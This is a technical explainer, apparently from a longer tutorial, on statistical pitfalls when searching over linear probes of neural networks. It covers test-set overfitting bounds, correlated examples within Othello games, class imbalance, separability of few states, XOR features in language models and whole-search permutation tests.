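The attack is harder with more classes. Feldman and colleagues proved that with *c* classes, *k* scores can raise the accuracy above 1/*c* by at most about max{√(*k*/(*cn*)), *k*/*n*}, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is larger when *k* is below *n*/*c*. In that range, their efficient attack gained only √(*k*/(*c*²*n*)), which left open whether the required number of scores grows in proportion to *c* or to *c*². *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya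 and Suresh, 2019) settled this with an efficient attack that matches the upper limit up to logarithmic factors. (This is a different Acharya from the one who probed language models for character information.) The number of scores needed for a given gain grows in proportion to *c*, so eight classes take about four times as many as two.

The attack fixes all its queries in advance, and only its final answer depends on the scores. With a single query, it labels every example "1". If at least 1/*c* of those labels are correct, it keeps them as its final answer, and otherwise it labels every example "2". The fast growth comes from using the scores to build a new predictor. A researcher who picks the best probe from a fixed list doesn't do this, but one who picks the ten best probes on the test set and averages their predictions does something similar.

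These bounds describe worst cases. The theory assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels and tries to exploit the scores. A real analyst usually starts with a decent model, so luck can help only on the hard examples. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit ImageNet, a test set of 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy. After 5,200 queries, an attack guided by the model's confidence scores raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident raised it by 1.44 points, and also restricting the answer to the model's top two guesses brought the gain to 3.0 points. Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning practitioner would do anything so elaborate by accident. They also cite studies in which the best models kept most of their advantage on newly collected test images, and Acharya and Suresh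 note that adaptivity had a negligible effect there.

Probing gives an analyst less freedom still, because the weights come from separate training data and each probe must be a linear function of the activations. For most searches, the table above is therefore a better guide than the adaptive bounds. In the worst case, however, repeated scoring can reveal every label in a small test set. Someone could start from any list of answers for 200 two-class examples, change one answer at a time, and see whether the accuracy rises or falls. They would know every label after 201 scores, fewer than the 480 in the invented search.

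### Counting games instead of tokens

The *n* in the formulas is the number of independent examples. An Othello game has up to 60 moves, so 50 games provide up to about 3,000 positions, but neighbouring positions share most of the board. A probe that is right by luck about the position after move 20 will often be right about the position after move 21 too, so *n* is smaller than the number of positions.

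Survey statisticians have long had this problem with people from the same household or town. They correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (*B* − 1)ρ, where *B* is the number of examples per group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines the intraclass correlation ρ as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if the results for examples in the same game are unrelated and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. The effective number of examples is the actual number divided by the design effect. Even a weak correlation can reduce it substantially. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample.

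The table applies this to 3,000 positions from 50 games, with 60 positions each and a search over 100 independent two-class probes.

| Intraclass correlation ρ | Effective number of examples | Average best accuracy without signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 52.3% |
| 0.1 | 435 | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 62.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 67.6% |

The relevant correlation is between the probe's successes on positions in the same game, and it depends on the target. If the target is whether Black goes on to win, the label is the same for all 60 positions. The activations may also have features that persist through the game, so an uninformative probe could easily make the same prediction 60 times and be right every time or wrong every time. For a target like mine/yours, which changes sign with every move, an uninformative probe's successes are likely to be less correlated. Targets in the same search can therefore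 have different effective sample sizes, and those with the fewest effective examples are the most likely to score highest by luck.

A researcher who doesn't know ρ can use the number of games, *N*, instead. A probe's accuracy within one game is between 0 and 1, so if its average across games is *p*, its variance is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which it reaches only if the accuracy in every game is 0 or 1. If the games are independent and equally long, σ is therefore at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), and looking up *N* in the inflation table gives a pessimistic answer.

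One can also estimate σ from the data by computing the accuracy in each game and dividing the standard deviation of these accuracies by √*N*. Clustered standard errors generalize this method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for benchmarks with several questions about the same text, and describes them as a sliding scale between treating all questions as independent and treating each group as a single observation. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level have false-positive rates of 8% to 12%. So it's best to have at least about 50 games, however many tokens they contain.

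The invented search avoids the problem because its 200 positions come from 200 games. If they came from 50 games, with four positions each, the effective number of positions could be as low as 50. In that case, the best of 480 guessing probes would score about 71% on average, so a best score of 63% would be worse than expected from guessing.

The independent unit can also be a word. Acharya and colleagues used 800 examples per task, covering between 405 and 757 different words. They kept all examples of a word in the same cross-validation fold, so no probe was tested on a word from its training data. If repeated examples of a word add no information, the maximum inflation from choosing among 12 layers rises from 2.9 points for 800 examples to 4.0 for 405. Li and colleagues split individual positions at random into training and validation sets, so positions from the same game could end up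 in both. Their validation scores are therefore a weaker test of how the probes would do on new games.

### Unequal classes

The inflation table assumes that classes are equally common, which is rarely true in a search over target definitions. Suppose one definition splits the positions 50/50 and a probe predicts it with 70% accuracy, while another definition is "no" 90% of the time. If the researcher ranks the definitions by accuracy, the second wins even if its probe always outputs "no", and more test data would not change this. Subtracting each target's chance level from its score helps if the chance level is the right one. For Othello boards, Nanda and colleagues computed a stricter baseline than always answering "empty". It predicts the most common state of each square at each move number in 60,000 training games, and reaches 61.8% accuracy without using any activations.

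Balanced accuracy avoids the need for a separate baseline. It is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a probe that always outputs "no" gets 100% on one class, 0% on the other, and 50% overall. Any two-class probe that ignores its input averages 50%, whatever the class frequencies. The disadvantage is that the rare class counts for half the score and has few examples. For a probe that guesses each class half the time, the standard deviation is

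¼ √(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>),

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of examples in the two classes. For 100 and 100 this is 3.5 points, as before. For 20 and 180 it is 5.9 points, the same as for 72 balanced examples. The best of 480 independent probes then averages about 68% instead of 61%.

AUROC, which looks only at how a probe ranks the examples, doesn't depend on the class frequencies on average either, and it needs no cutoff between "yes" and "no". Without signal its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is

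√((*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + 1)/(12 *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>)).

That gives 0.041 for 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and 0.068 for 20 positive and 180 negative. The best of 480 independent probes would average an AUROC of 0.62 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. With 20 positive examples and a long search, an AUROC of 0.7 is therefore about what one would expect when there is no signal, though readers often treat it as modest but real evidence of one.

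For rare classes, some researchers prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Nanda and colleagues used F1 for their probe of whether a move had flipped a disc, because most discs don't flip on any given move. The probe's F1 rose from 74.8% at the lowest layer to 97.1% at the sixth. But F1's chance level depends on how common the class is. A probe that always answers "yes" scores 18% if one example in ten is positive and 67% if half are, so F1 is a poor way to compare target definitions with different frequencies.

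Balanced accuracy or AUROC is usually the better metric for a search over definitions, and the researcher should choose the metric before seeing the results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly picks the best of 32 layers by AUROC because AUROC is also its final measure, and notes that earlier work chose layers by accuracy while reporting AUROC.

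### The gap between the two Othello targets

Nanda and colleagues' best linear probes scored 75.0% for black/white/empty and 99.6% for mine/yours/empty on 1,000 test games. Suppose each game counts as only one example, which is pessimistic because each game has dozens of positions and each position has 64 squares. Even so, the standard deviation of a score is at most 1.6 points. Two targets and eight layers make 16 comparisons, and the best of 16 independent scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The search would therefore add about 3 points at most, while the gap between the two targets is 24.6 points.

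If a probe's true accuracy is 75%, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it scores 99.6% or more on 1,000 independent games to at most exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.246²), which is less than 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>. Nobody could try enough definitions to make a gap this large likely by luck, even while looking at the test games.

The ranking of the layers is much less certain. From the sixth layer to the eighth, the mine/yours probes score 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.5%. These scores differ by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, while the standard deviation at this accuracy on 1,000 games is as much as 0.22 points. The uncertainty about the differences is probably smaller than this suggests, because the probes share the same test games. Still, a claim that the board is most decodable at the seventh layer would need more evidence than the claim that it is decodable at all.

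## When the data contain only a few distinct states

Counting games instead of positions works when a dataset has hundreds of games, but many probing datasets contain far fewer distinct situations. A researcher might fill each of eight prompt templates with 500 names, or reach each of eight Othello boards by 500 different move orders. Both datasets have 4,000 examples but only eight states, where a state is a situation whose examples all get the same label.

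A two-class target splits the states into two groups, so *S* states allow 2<sup>*S*−1</sup> − 1 distinct targets. Ten boards gave 511 by this count, and eight states give 127. Of those 127 targets, 35 put four states in each group.

Every two-class target definition, however elaborate, amounts to one of these 127 splits. "Black leads by more than five discs" and "a corner is occupied" are the same target if they divide the eight boards in the same way. If we drew one of the 127 splits at random for each of 12 definitions, the probability that at least two definitions would get the same split is 41%.

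### Why a probe can separate almost any split

Averaging the activations over all examples of a state gives one point per state. A two-class linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two.

Four points at the corners of a square can be split into two groups in seven ways. A line can make six of these splits, by cutting off one corner or by separating two neighbouring corners from the other two. It cannot separate one diagonal pair from the other, which is the XOR problem that the black/white probe failed on. Lifting one corner off the page turns the four points into a pyramid, and a plane can then make all seven splits.

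The same thing happens with more states. A probe on *D* activations has *D* weights and a constant, so requiring it to output exactly +1 or −1 at each of *S* points gives *S* equations with *D* + 1 unknowns. If *D* is at least *S* − 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for every labeling. Seven activations are therefore enough for eight such states, and Othello-GPT's 512 activations are enough for 513.

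In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula that also applies in fewer dimensions. It gives *L*(*S*, *D*), the number of labelings of *S* points in general position that a flat boundary can produce in *D* dimensions.

1. Add one more point. Every labeling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way, since the new point is on one side of the boundary or the other.
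2. A labeling extends in both ways if some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side.
3. Forcing a boundary through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so there are *L*(*S*, *D* − 1) such labelings.
4. Hence *L*(*S* + 1, *D*) = *L*(*S*, *D*) + *L*(*S*, *D* − 1). Starting from one point, which has two labelings, this gives *L*(*S*, *D*) = 2 × [C(*S* − 1, 0) + C(*S* − 1, 1) + … + C(*S* − 1, *D*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

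Halving this and subtracting the split that puts everything in one group gives the number of separable splits. For eight states:

| Dimensions | Separable splits (of 127) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 98 |
| 5 | 119 |
| 6 | 126 |
| 7 or more | 127 |

Highly structured experimental designs can break the assumption of general position. Suppose the eight states are the combinations of three yes/no variables, and each variable adds its own vector to the activations. The eight points are then the corners of a box, and only 51 of the 127 splits are separable. Of the 35 balanced splits, only seven are separable. Three of these divide the states by a single variable, and the other four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the rest.

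A probe can still score poorly on a separable split, because examples of the same state differ from one another. Suppose the states' averages are all the same distance δ apart, and examples scatter around them with standard deviation σ in every direction. A probe that uses the difference between the two groups' averages then has accuracy Φ(δ/(σ√(2*S*))) on any balanced split, where Φ is the normal probability from earlier. With δ = 10σ, this is 99.4% for eight states but 69% for 200. Arbitrary splits therefore become much harder to decode as the number of states grows, even if there are enough dimensions for all of them.

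### Why more examples do not help

If the researcher in the hypothetical search tests the 12 definitions on the eight boards, using new move orders for the test examples, all 12 could score about 99%.

A larger test set reduces selection inflation, but it doesn't fix this problem. The probe gets 99% of new examples from these eight boards right, and it would still get 99% with a million examples. That accuracy doesn't establish that the network represents, for example, whether a corner is occupied. The sample size for that claim is eight, because the dataset contains only eight boards.

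Testing on states absent from the training data is more informative. With four boards in each group, the researcher can train on three from each, test on the remaining two, and repeat this for all 16 pairs. If the points are equally far apart, the training boards give no information about the other two, and a probe for an arbitrary split averages 50% accuracy. The test pair needs one board from each group because holding out a single board leaves its group smaller in the training data, which biases the probe towards the wrong answer.

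### Decoding every split of eight conditions

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, deliberately decoded all 35 balanced splits of eight task conditions. Two monkeys saw one of four images in each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct response, and whether it earned a reward, depended on the image and on which of two sets of rules applied. The rules switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. The four images and two sets of rules made up the eight conditions. Only three of the 35 splits matched an obvious task variable: the current rules, the reward or the correct action.

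Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas, trained linear decoders on some trials from all eight conditions, and tested them on other trials from those conditions. Just before the monkeys' brains could respond to a new image, the average accuracy over all 35 splits was 70% to 75%, depending on the area. After the image appeared, it was 88% to 89%. This is well above what the box arrangement would produce. When the researchers simulated boxes that matched the other properties of their data, the averages were always lower than the real ones.

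They also trained decoders on some conditions and tested them on the others. After the image appeared, a decoder of activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex identified the current rules with about 90% accuracy on new trials but at chance on new conditions. Before the image appeared, accuracy in another part was about 90% on new trials and about 80% on new conditions. The usual test uses only new trials, so it could not distinguish these two cases.

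Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8. It learned to output whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders trained on the second hidden layer could distinguish the two groups in all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into groups of four, with an average accuracy of 96%, although the network had been trained on only two of these splits. Someone trying different balanced definitions of the target would therefore have succeeded with every one. When the decoders were tested on digits left out of their training, only the two splits the network had learned did significantly better than chance.

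*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses the same average over 35 splits to follow how neural activity changes during learning. Its second experiment varies only colour and stimulus set, which leaves three balanced splits: colour, set, and the XOR of the two.

### XORs in language models

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, began as an attempt to refute the researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had suggested that if a language model linearly represents two features, it will often represent their XOR too, even with no obvious use for it. The post used 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not", meaning that exactly one of them was present.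 The probes were perfect or nearly perfect for every XOR tested, including that of two arbitrary words at the end of random text.

If "Alice" and "not" each added a fixed vector to the activations, the four combinations would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe for their XOR could get more than three of the four right. The chance level for such an XOR is therefore effectively 75%, which is also the accuracy of a probe for "Alice or not" on the XOR labels. Any interaction between the two features can move the fourth corner out of the plane, which lets a linear probe get all four right. According to one reply, this may happen by accident, for example because both features use some of the same attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), so the representation of one feature changes slightly when the other is present.

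The effect isn't universal. Another commenter, using a different model and Amazon reviews, got over 90% for each feature, but the XOR did not exceed the 75% baseline. In the small model Pythia-70m, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training. When the post's author shuffled LLaMA's weights, the words remained decodable but their XOR did not beat the baseline. Having many dimensions is therefore not enough if the network doesn't use them to move the states apart.

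In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) proposes another explanation, that a network computing any one combination of two features also makes their other combinations readable. Newgas trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with only three inputs on at a time. Each neuron's weight on an input was close to one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, so for any two inputs there are four types of neuron: those with positive weights on both (A), only the first (B1), only the second (B2), or neither (C). The table shows their approximate outputs when the other inputs are off. Newgas gives the combination of these outputs that produces AND, and solving the same equations for XOR gives the last column.

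| Inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND = 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | XOR = (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| on, off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| on, on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe can read XOR from the network, although nobody trained the network to compute it. The probe needs weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for AND or either input alone, so a strong penalty on large weights would make XOR harder to read.

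Even so, linear probes can't read every combination in a real model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested Pythia models of several sizes on a task about agreement between tokens. A probe with a product term beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points.

The number of dimensions in a network's layers also limits how many XORs it can represent linearly. A commenter on the LessWrong post used a theorem by Forster to show that making the XORs of all subsets of *n* yes/no features linearly readable takes at least about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations per layer, too few for 25 features. But 25 features have 33 million possible states, and a typical probing dataset contains very few of them.

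The same post includes a small test on new states. A probe for whether a statement is true, trained on the "Alice:" statements, also worked on the "Bob:" statements, but probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a similar test on DINOv3, a vision model, training probes to predict the positions of people and animals in drawings. The average correlation with the true positions was 0.91 on new drawings in the same style and 0.65 on drawings in a different style. For an untrained copy of the model, the averages were 0.51 and 0.23.

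### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test compares the real score with the scores for shuffled labels. With few states, the researcher has to shuffle the labels of whole states. Shuffling the 4,000 labels individually would give examples of the same board different labels, which no probe could predict, so the shuffled scores would stay near 50%. A real score of 99% would then look highly significant even if every other split of the eight boards also scored 99%.

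Shuffling whole states leaves few possible labelings. There are 70 ways to give four of eight states the label "yes", but swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change the score, so only 35 are distinct. Even if the real labeling scores higher than the other 34, the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. With six states split evenly, it can't be lower than 0.1.

| States | Balanced splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
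| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.0079 |
| 12 | 462 | 0.0022 |

Running more shuffles doesn't lower the limit. Out of 10,000 random shuffles of eight states, about 286 will reproduce the real split. A program that counts only shuffles with a strictly higher score ignores these ties and may report a p-value of 0.0001, which is too small by a factor of almost 300.

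Searching over definitions raises the limit, which is the smallest p-value the search can reach. If one of the 35 balanced splits is the easiest to decode for reasons unrelated to the variable of interest, a researcher who tries 12 different balanced definitions has a 12/35, or 34%, chance of including it. No result of that search can therefore have a p-value below 0.34. Even with two definitions, the limit is 2/35, or 0.057, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Trying more layers or regularisation strengths doesn't change the limit, because it adds no new splits. For a search over 12 balanced definitions to reach 0.05, the dataset needs about 12 states, for which the limit is 12/462, or 0.026.

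## Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

The best of the 480 probes scored 63% on positions from 200 games. If there is no signal anywhere, the probability of a best score this high is between 1 in 240 and 1 in 15, depending on how strongly the scores are correlated. The usual threshold of 1 in 20 is within that range, so the researcher still can't tell whether the result is significant.

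With a whole-search permutation test, the researcher doesn't have to guess about correlation. They shuffle the boards so that they no longer match the activations, repeat the entire search, and record the best score. Doing this many times shows how well the best of these 480 probes does when the activations and boards are unrelated.

### The procedure

1. Leave the activations alone and shuffle the board states across games, so that each game's activations go with the boards of a randomly drawn game. Training games swap only with training games, and test games only with test games.
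2. Compute the labels for all 12 target definitions from the shuffled boards.
3. Train all 480 probes on these labels.
4. Score them on the test games and apply the same selection rule as in the real search.
5. Record the best score. This is a null maximum.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 *B* times, with a new shuffle each time.
7. Compute *p* = (1 + number of null maxima at least as high as the real best score) / (*B* + 1).

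Hebart's teaching slides on decoding brain scans, *Statistics for MVPA*, summarize this procedure as "Permute and then do everything the same as done originally".

The formula includes the ones because the real search counts as one of the *B* + 1 searches. Without them, *p* could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. If the activations carry no information about the boards, the real pairing is just another random pairing, and the real best score is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. The formula divides that rank by *B* + 1, so *p* is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Gröger and colleagues, who take the formula from Phipson and Smyth's 2010 paper *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, prove that this guarantee holds for any summary of many scores, including the maximum. Shuffled scores that tie the real best score raise *p*, and ties are common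 because accuracy on 200 positions can take only 201 values.

With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), so it takes at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05. More shuffles also make the estimate of *p* more precise. If the true probability is 5%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 200 shuffles and 0.7 with 1,000. Gröger and colleagues found that their 5% cutoff stabilized after about 50 shuffles, and they recommend at least 200.

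### An example with 19 shuffles

Suppose the researcher runs 19 shuffled searches and gets these null maxima:

56.5, 57, 57.5, 57.5, 58, 58, 58.5, 58.5, 58.5, 59, 59, 59.5, 59.5, 60, 60.5, 61, 61.5, 63 and 64%.

Two of them are at least 63%, so *p* = (1 + 2)/(19 + 1) = 0.15.

If the researcher instead retrains only the winning probe on the same 19 shuffles, keeping its target, layer and regularisation strength fixed, the probe scores between 44% and 57%. None of these scores reaches 63%, so *p* = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05, which many people would report as significant. This would be the right test if the researcher had chosen that probe in advance, but it doesn't account for the other 479 chances to get a high score.

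Nineteen shuffles are too few in practice. Even if each null maximum had only a 1 in 15 chance of reaching 63%, two or more of the 19 would reach it in about 36% of such tests.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports both kinds of test. It looks for a direction in a language model's activations that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale, in five levels of 15. The researchers built the direction by contrasting the 30 roles at one end with the 30 at the other. The evidence for the ordering was strong when they kept the direction fixed and shuffled only the role labels. It was weaker when they rebuilt the direction for each shuffle, because a direction built from shuffled labels also partly orders the two groups used to build it. They used 20,000 shuffles and concluded that they could not treat the entire five-level order as an independent finding.

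A related mistake is to compare the best real score with the average shuffled score. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for correctness in medical question answering, using four language models and four styles of writing. With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which looks like chance. But the best layer in each of the 16 combinations of model and style averaged 0.557, and the highest reached 0.622. The scores with real labels were 0.71 to 0.77, so the paper's conclusion holds under the stricter comparison, though it would not have held with a real score of 0.60.

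### One shuffle for all targets and layers

The researcher should shuffle the boards once per repetition and use the result everywhere, for two reasons.

The targets are all computed from the same board. If the labels for "Black leads" and "Black leads by more than five discs" were shuffled separately, some positions would be labeled as having a Black lead of more than five discs but no Black lead. Shuffling the boards and then computing the labels prevents this.

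The shuffle also has to preserve the correlation between scores, because that correlation affects how high the best score gets. A game's activations at layers 5 and 6 are similar, and a common shuffle pairs them both with the same wrong board. If the layer 5 probe scores high by chance, the layer 6 probe usually will too, as in the real search. With a separate shuffle for every probe, the 480 scores would be nearly independent. If the effective number of comparisons is 30, the null maxima would then average about 61% instead of 57%, and a real best score of 61% would look ordinary. Brain-imaging researchers also preserve this correlation. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, for example, permutes complete brain images to keep the dependence between the tests within each image.

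The shuffled search must also include everything the real one did. If the researcher tried 12 targets and wrote up three, all 12 belong in the test. Any tuning has to be repeated too. In one of its tests, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes from a language model's internal states how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, chose the regularisation strength again for each of 1,000 shuffles.

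A program can't fully repeat a search on shuffled labels if a person made choices along the way, such as moving a cutoff from five discs to six after looking at the test errors, because it can't work out what they would have changed after seeing different errors. They could include every cutoff they might plausibly have chosen, which makes the search larger, or score the final choice on new games.

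### Shuffling whole games

Permutation tests assume exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis the shuffled data must be as likely as the real data. Hebart lists the idea that these tests are free of assumptions as a misunderstanding. Single positions usually aren't exchangeable.

Suppose the target in the earlier example, with 3,000 test positions from 50 games, is whether Black goes on to win. If the researcher shuffles the labels position by position, the best of 100 uninformative probes will score about 52%, but on the real labels the best one could average as high as 68%. Nearly every search over useless probes would then look significant.

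Shuffling whole games solves this. It pairs each game's activations with another game's boards, move by move, so labels within a game stay correlated and move numbers stay aligned. A probe that has only learned that late boards are fuller keeps that advantage on the shuffled data, so the advantage raises the null maxima as well as the real score. For text, the unit to shuffle would be a document or a prompt template.

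Sometimes it makes more sense to shuffle within units. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, the examples are grouped by scenario, and each example has one of four labels. For each scenario, the paper drew a random permutation of the four labels and applied it to every example in the scenario, so examples that shared a label before still shared one afterwards. It permuted only the training labels, which is fine because its test set was separate. Under cross-validation, every label is used for both training and testing, and Hebart considers it invalid to shuffle only the training labels or only the test labels.

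Restricting the shuffles reduces their number, which raises the smallest possible p-value. One of Hebart's study questions describes a brain scan with eight runs (continuous stretches of scanning) and one example of each of two conditions per run. Swapping the two labels within runs gives 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 labelings. Half of these are mirror images of the other half and give the same accuracy, so 128 are distinct and the smallest possible p-value is 1/128, or 0.008. With four runs it would be 1/8.

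### A p-value for every target

The whole-search test applies the maximum-statistic method, which the statisticians Westfall and Young described in a 1993 book on resampling. Neuroscientists adopted it for brain scans. Few people had used the method before 2002, so Nichols and Holmes wrote an introduction, *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, and provided free software.

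The method gives every target a p-value that accounts for the whole search. Let *T<sub>j</sub>* be the best score of target *j* over its 40 combinations of layer and regularisation strength. Its adjusted p-value is the probability that the highest score in the family would be at least *T<sub>j</sub>* if no target were decodable. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* calls this the single-step max*T* procedure. In the example with 19 shuffles, the winning target has an adjusted p-value of 0.15. A target whose best score is 60% has an adjusted p-value of (6 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.35, because six of the null maxima are at least that high.

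The researcher can also turn the null maxima into a single cutoff. *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* sets the cutoff at the (⌊α*N*⌋ + 1)th highest of *N* maxima, including the one from the real labels. With 999 shuffles and α = 0.05, that is the 51st highest of 1,000, and any target that scores above it is significant.

Brainder explains why this is enough to judge single targets. Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel showed in 1976 that one can reject the null hypothesis for a target, with a family-wise error rate of 5%, if a joint test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis for every set of targets containing it. With 12 targets, each target belongs to 2,048 sets, but using the maximum score makes it unnecessary to test them one by one. On each shuffle, the maximum over a smaller set is no higher than the maximum over all 12 targets, so a score above the cutoff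 for all 12 is also above the cutoff for every smaller set.

The same argument leads to the step-down version, which finds more:

1. Compare the highest-scoring target with the null maxima over all 12 targets.
2. If it is significant, remove it. Compare the next target with the null maxima over the remaining 11.
3. Continue until a target fails. That target and all lower-scoring ones are not significant.

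Removing the first target is valid because every set that contains it has already passed. The gain is small after one removal but can be large after several. Suppose a single uninformative target would reach a certain score 1.25% of the time. If the targets are independent, that score has an adjusted p-value of 14% in a family of 12 and 4.9% in a family of four. It therefore becomes significant at the 5% level if the researcher has already removed eight targets. Holm's method steps down in the same way but starts from the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and does not account for correlation.

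#### When the guarantee covers single targets

If no target in the family is decodable, the method keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less. Statisticians call this weak control. Strong control also limits the probability of any false positive among the undecodable targets to 5% when other targets are decodable. A researcher needs strong control to say which targets are decodable.

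Suppose three of the 12 targets are decodable and nine are not. If the labels of the nine, taken together, are independent of the activations, shuffling does not change the joint distribution of their scores. The highest of the nine real scores then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the cutoff for all 12, so strong control holds.

If the network represents whether Black leads, the overlapping label "Black leads by more than five discs" is also related to the activations, and its probe may well get a small p-value. That result isn't a statistical false positive, but it isn't evidence that the network uses a cutoff of five discs. The guarantee is only approximate for a target like black/white, which depends on the activations even though a linear probe cannot decode it.

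### Targets with different numbers of classes

So far, the method takes the highest accuracy over all targets, which works if they have the same chance level. Suppose one of the 12 targets has eight classes and scores 22% on the 200 positions. The chance level is 12.5%, and the probability of scoring 22% or more by guessing is about 0.00013, almost the same as for 63% with two classes. But a two-class probe that guesses will beat 22%, so the highest accuracy on every shuffle will be above 22%, and the eight-class target's adjusted p-value will be 1.

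P-values solve this problem because they have the same distribution for every target when there is no signal. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the resulting method, which uses the smallest p-value in place of the largest score. The shuffled searches already contain everything it needs:

1. For each target, collect its best scores from the real search and the *B* shuffled ones.
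2. Replace each of these *B* + 1 scores with the share of them that are at least as high. This is the score's p-value within its own target.
3. For the real search and for each shuffled one, take the smallest of the 12 p-values.
4. The overall *p* is the share of these *B* + 1 minima that are no larger than the real one.

The eight-class target now competes on equal terms, and so does a target with rare classes or few effective examples.

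The disadvantage is that permutation p-values come in steps of 1/(*B* + 1), so ties at the smallest value are common. With 99 shuffles, the smallest p-value is 0.01. If the 12 targets are independent, at least one reaches it by chance in 11% of shuffles, so the overall *p* can't be much lower than 0.11, however good the real score is. With 999 shuffles, this limit falls to 0.012. It's better to take the best score within each target first, because converting all 480 scores to p-values separately would raise the limit to 0.38, assuming the scores are independent.

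Another option is to subtract each target's average shuffled score from its real score and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. This takes fewer shuffles but assumes that the null distributions have similar shapes. Gröger and colleagues tried such z-scores on their similarity measures and found distortions where the null distribution was skewed. Null distributions are also skewed for accuracies with many classes and few examples.

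### Similarity between networks

Gröger and colleagues developed their version of the test for the search over pairs of layers described earlier. They used it to check the claim that language and vision models become more alike as they improve, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Their main data are 1,024 images with captions. A vision model processes the images, a language model processes the captions, and the researchers measure how similar the two sets of activations are for every pair of layers. To obtain a null distribution, they shuffle which image goes with which caption, use the same shuffle at all layers, recompute the similarity for every pair of layers, and record the highest value. They repeat this 200 to 500 times and take the cutoff τ that a null maximum exceeds at most 5% of the time. An observed maximum *T* then becomes the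 calibrated score

(*T* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if *T* is below τ. For example, an observed maximum of 0.55 with a cutoff of 0.40 gives 0.25. Perfect similarity remains 1.

For the random-number networks, the calibrated score did not rise with the number of layers. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth, because they selected the maximum after the correction. Testing only the winning probe also fails to correct for the selection.

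They then compared 204 pairs of real vision and language models. The drop in correlation with ability mentioned earlier, from 0.86 to 0.45, reflects both selection and layer-width bias. With a variant of centred kernel alignment that removes most of the width bias, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. This suggests that choosing the best pair of layers accounts for a good part of the apparent convergence, though setting low scores to zero may also flatten a trend.

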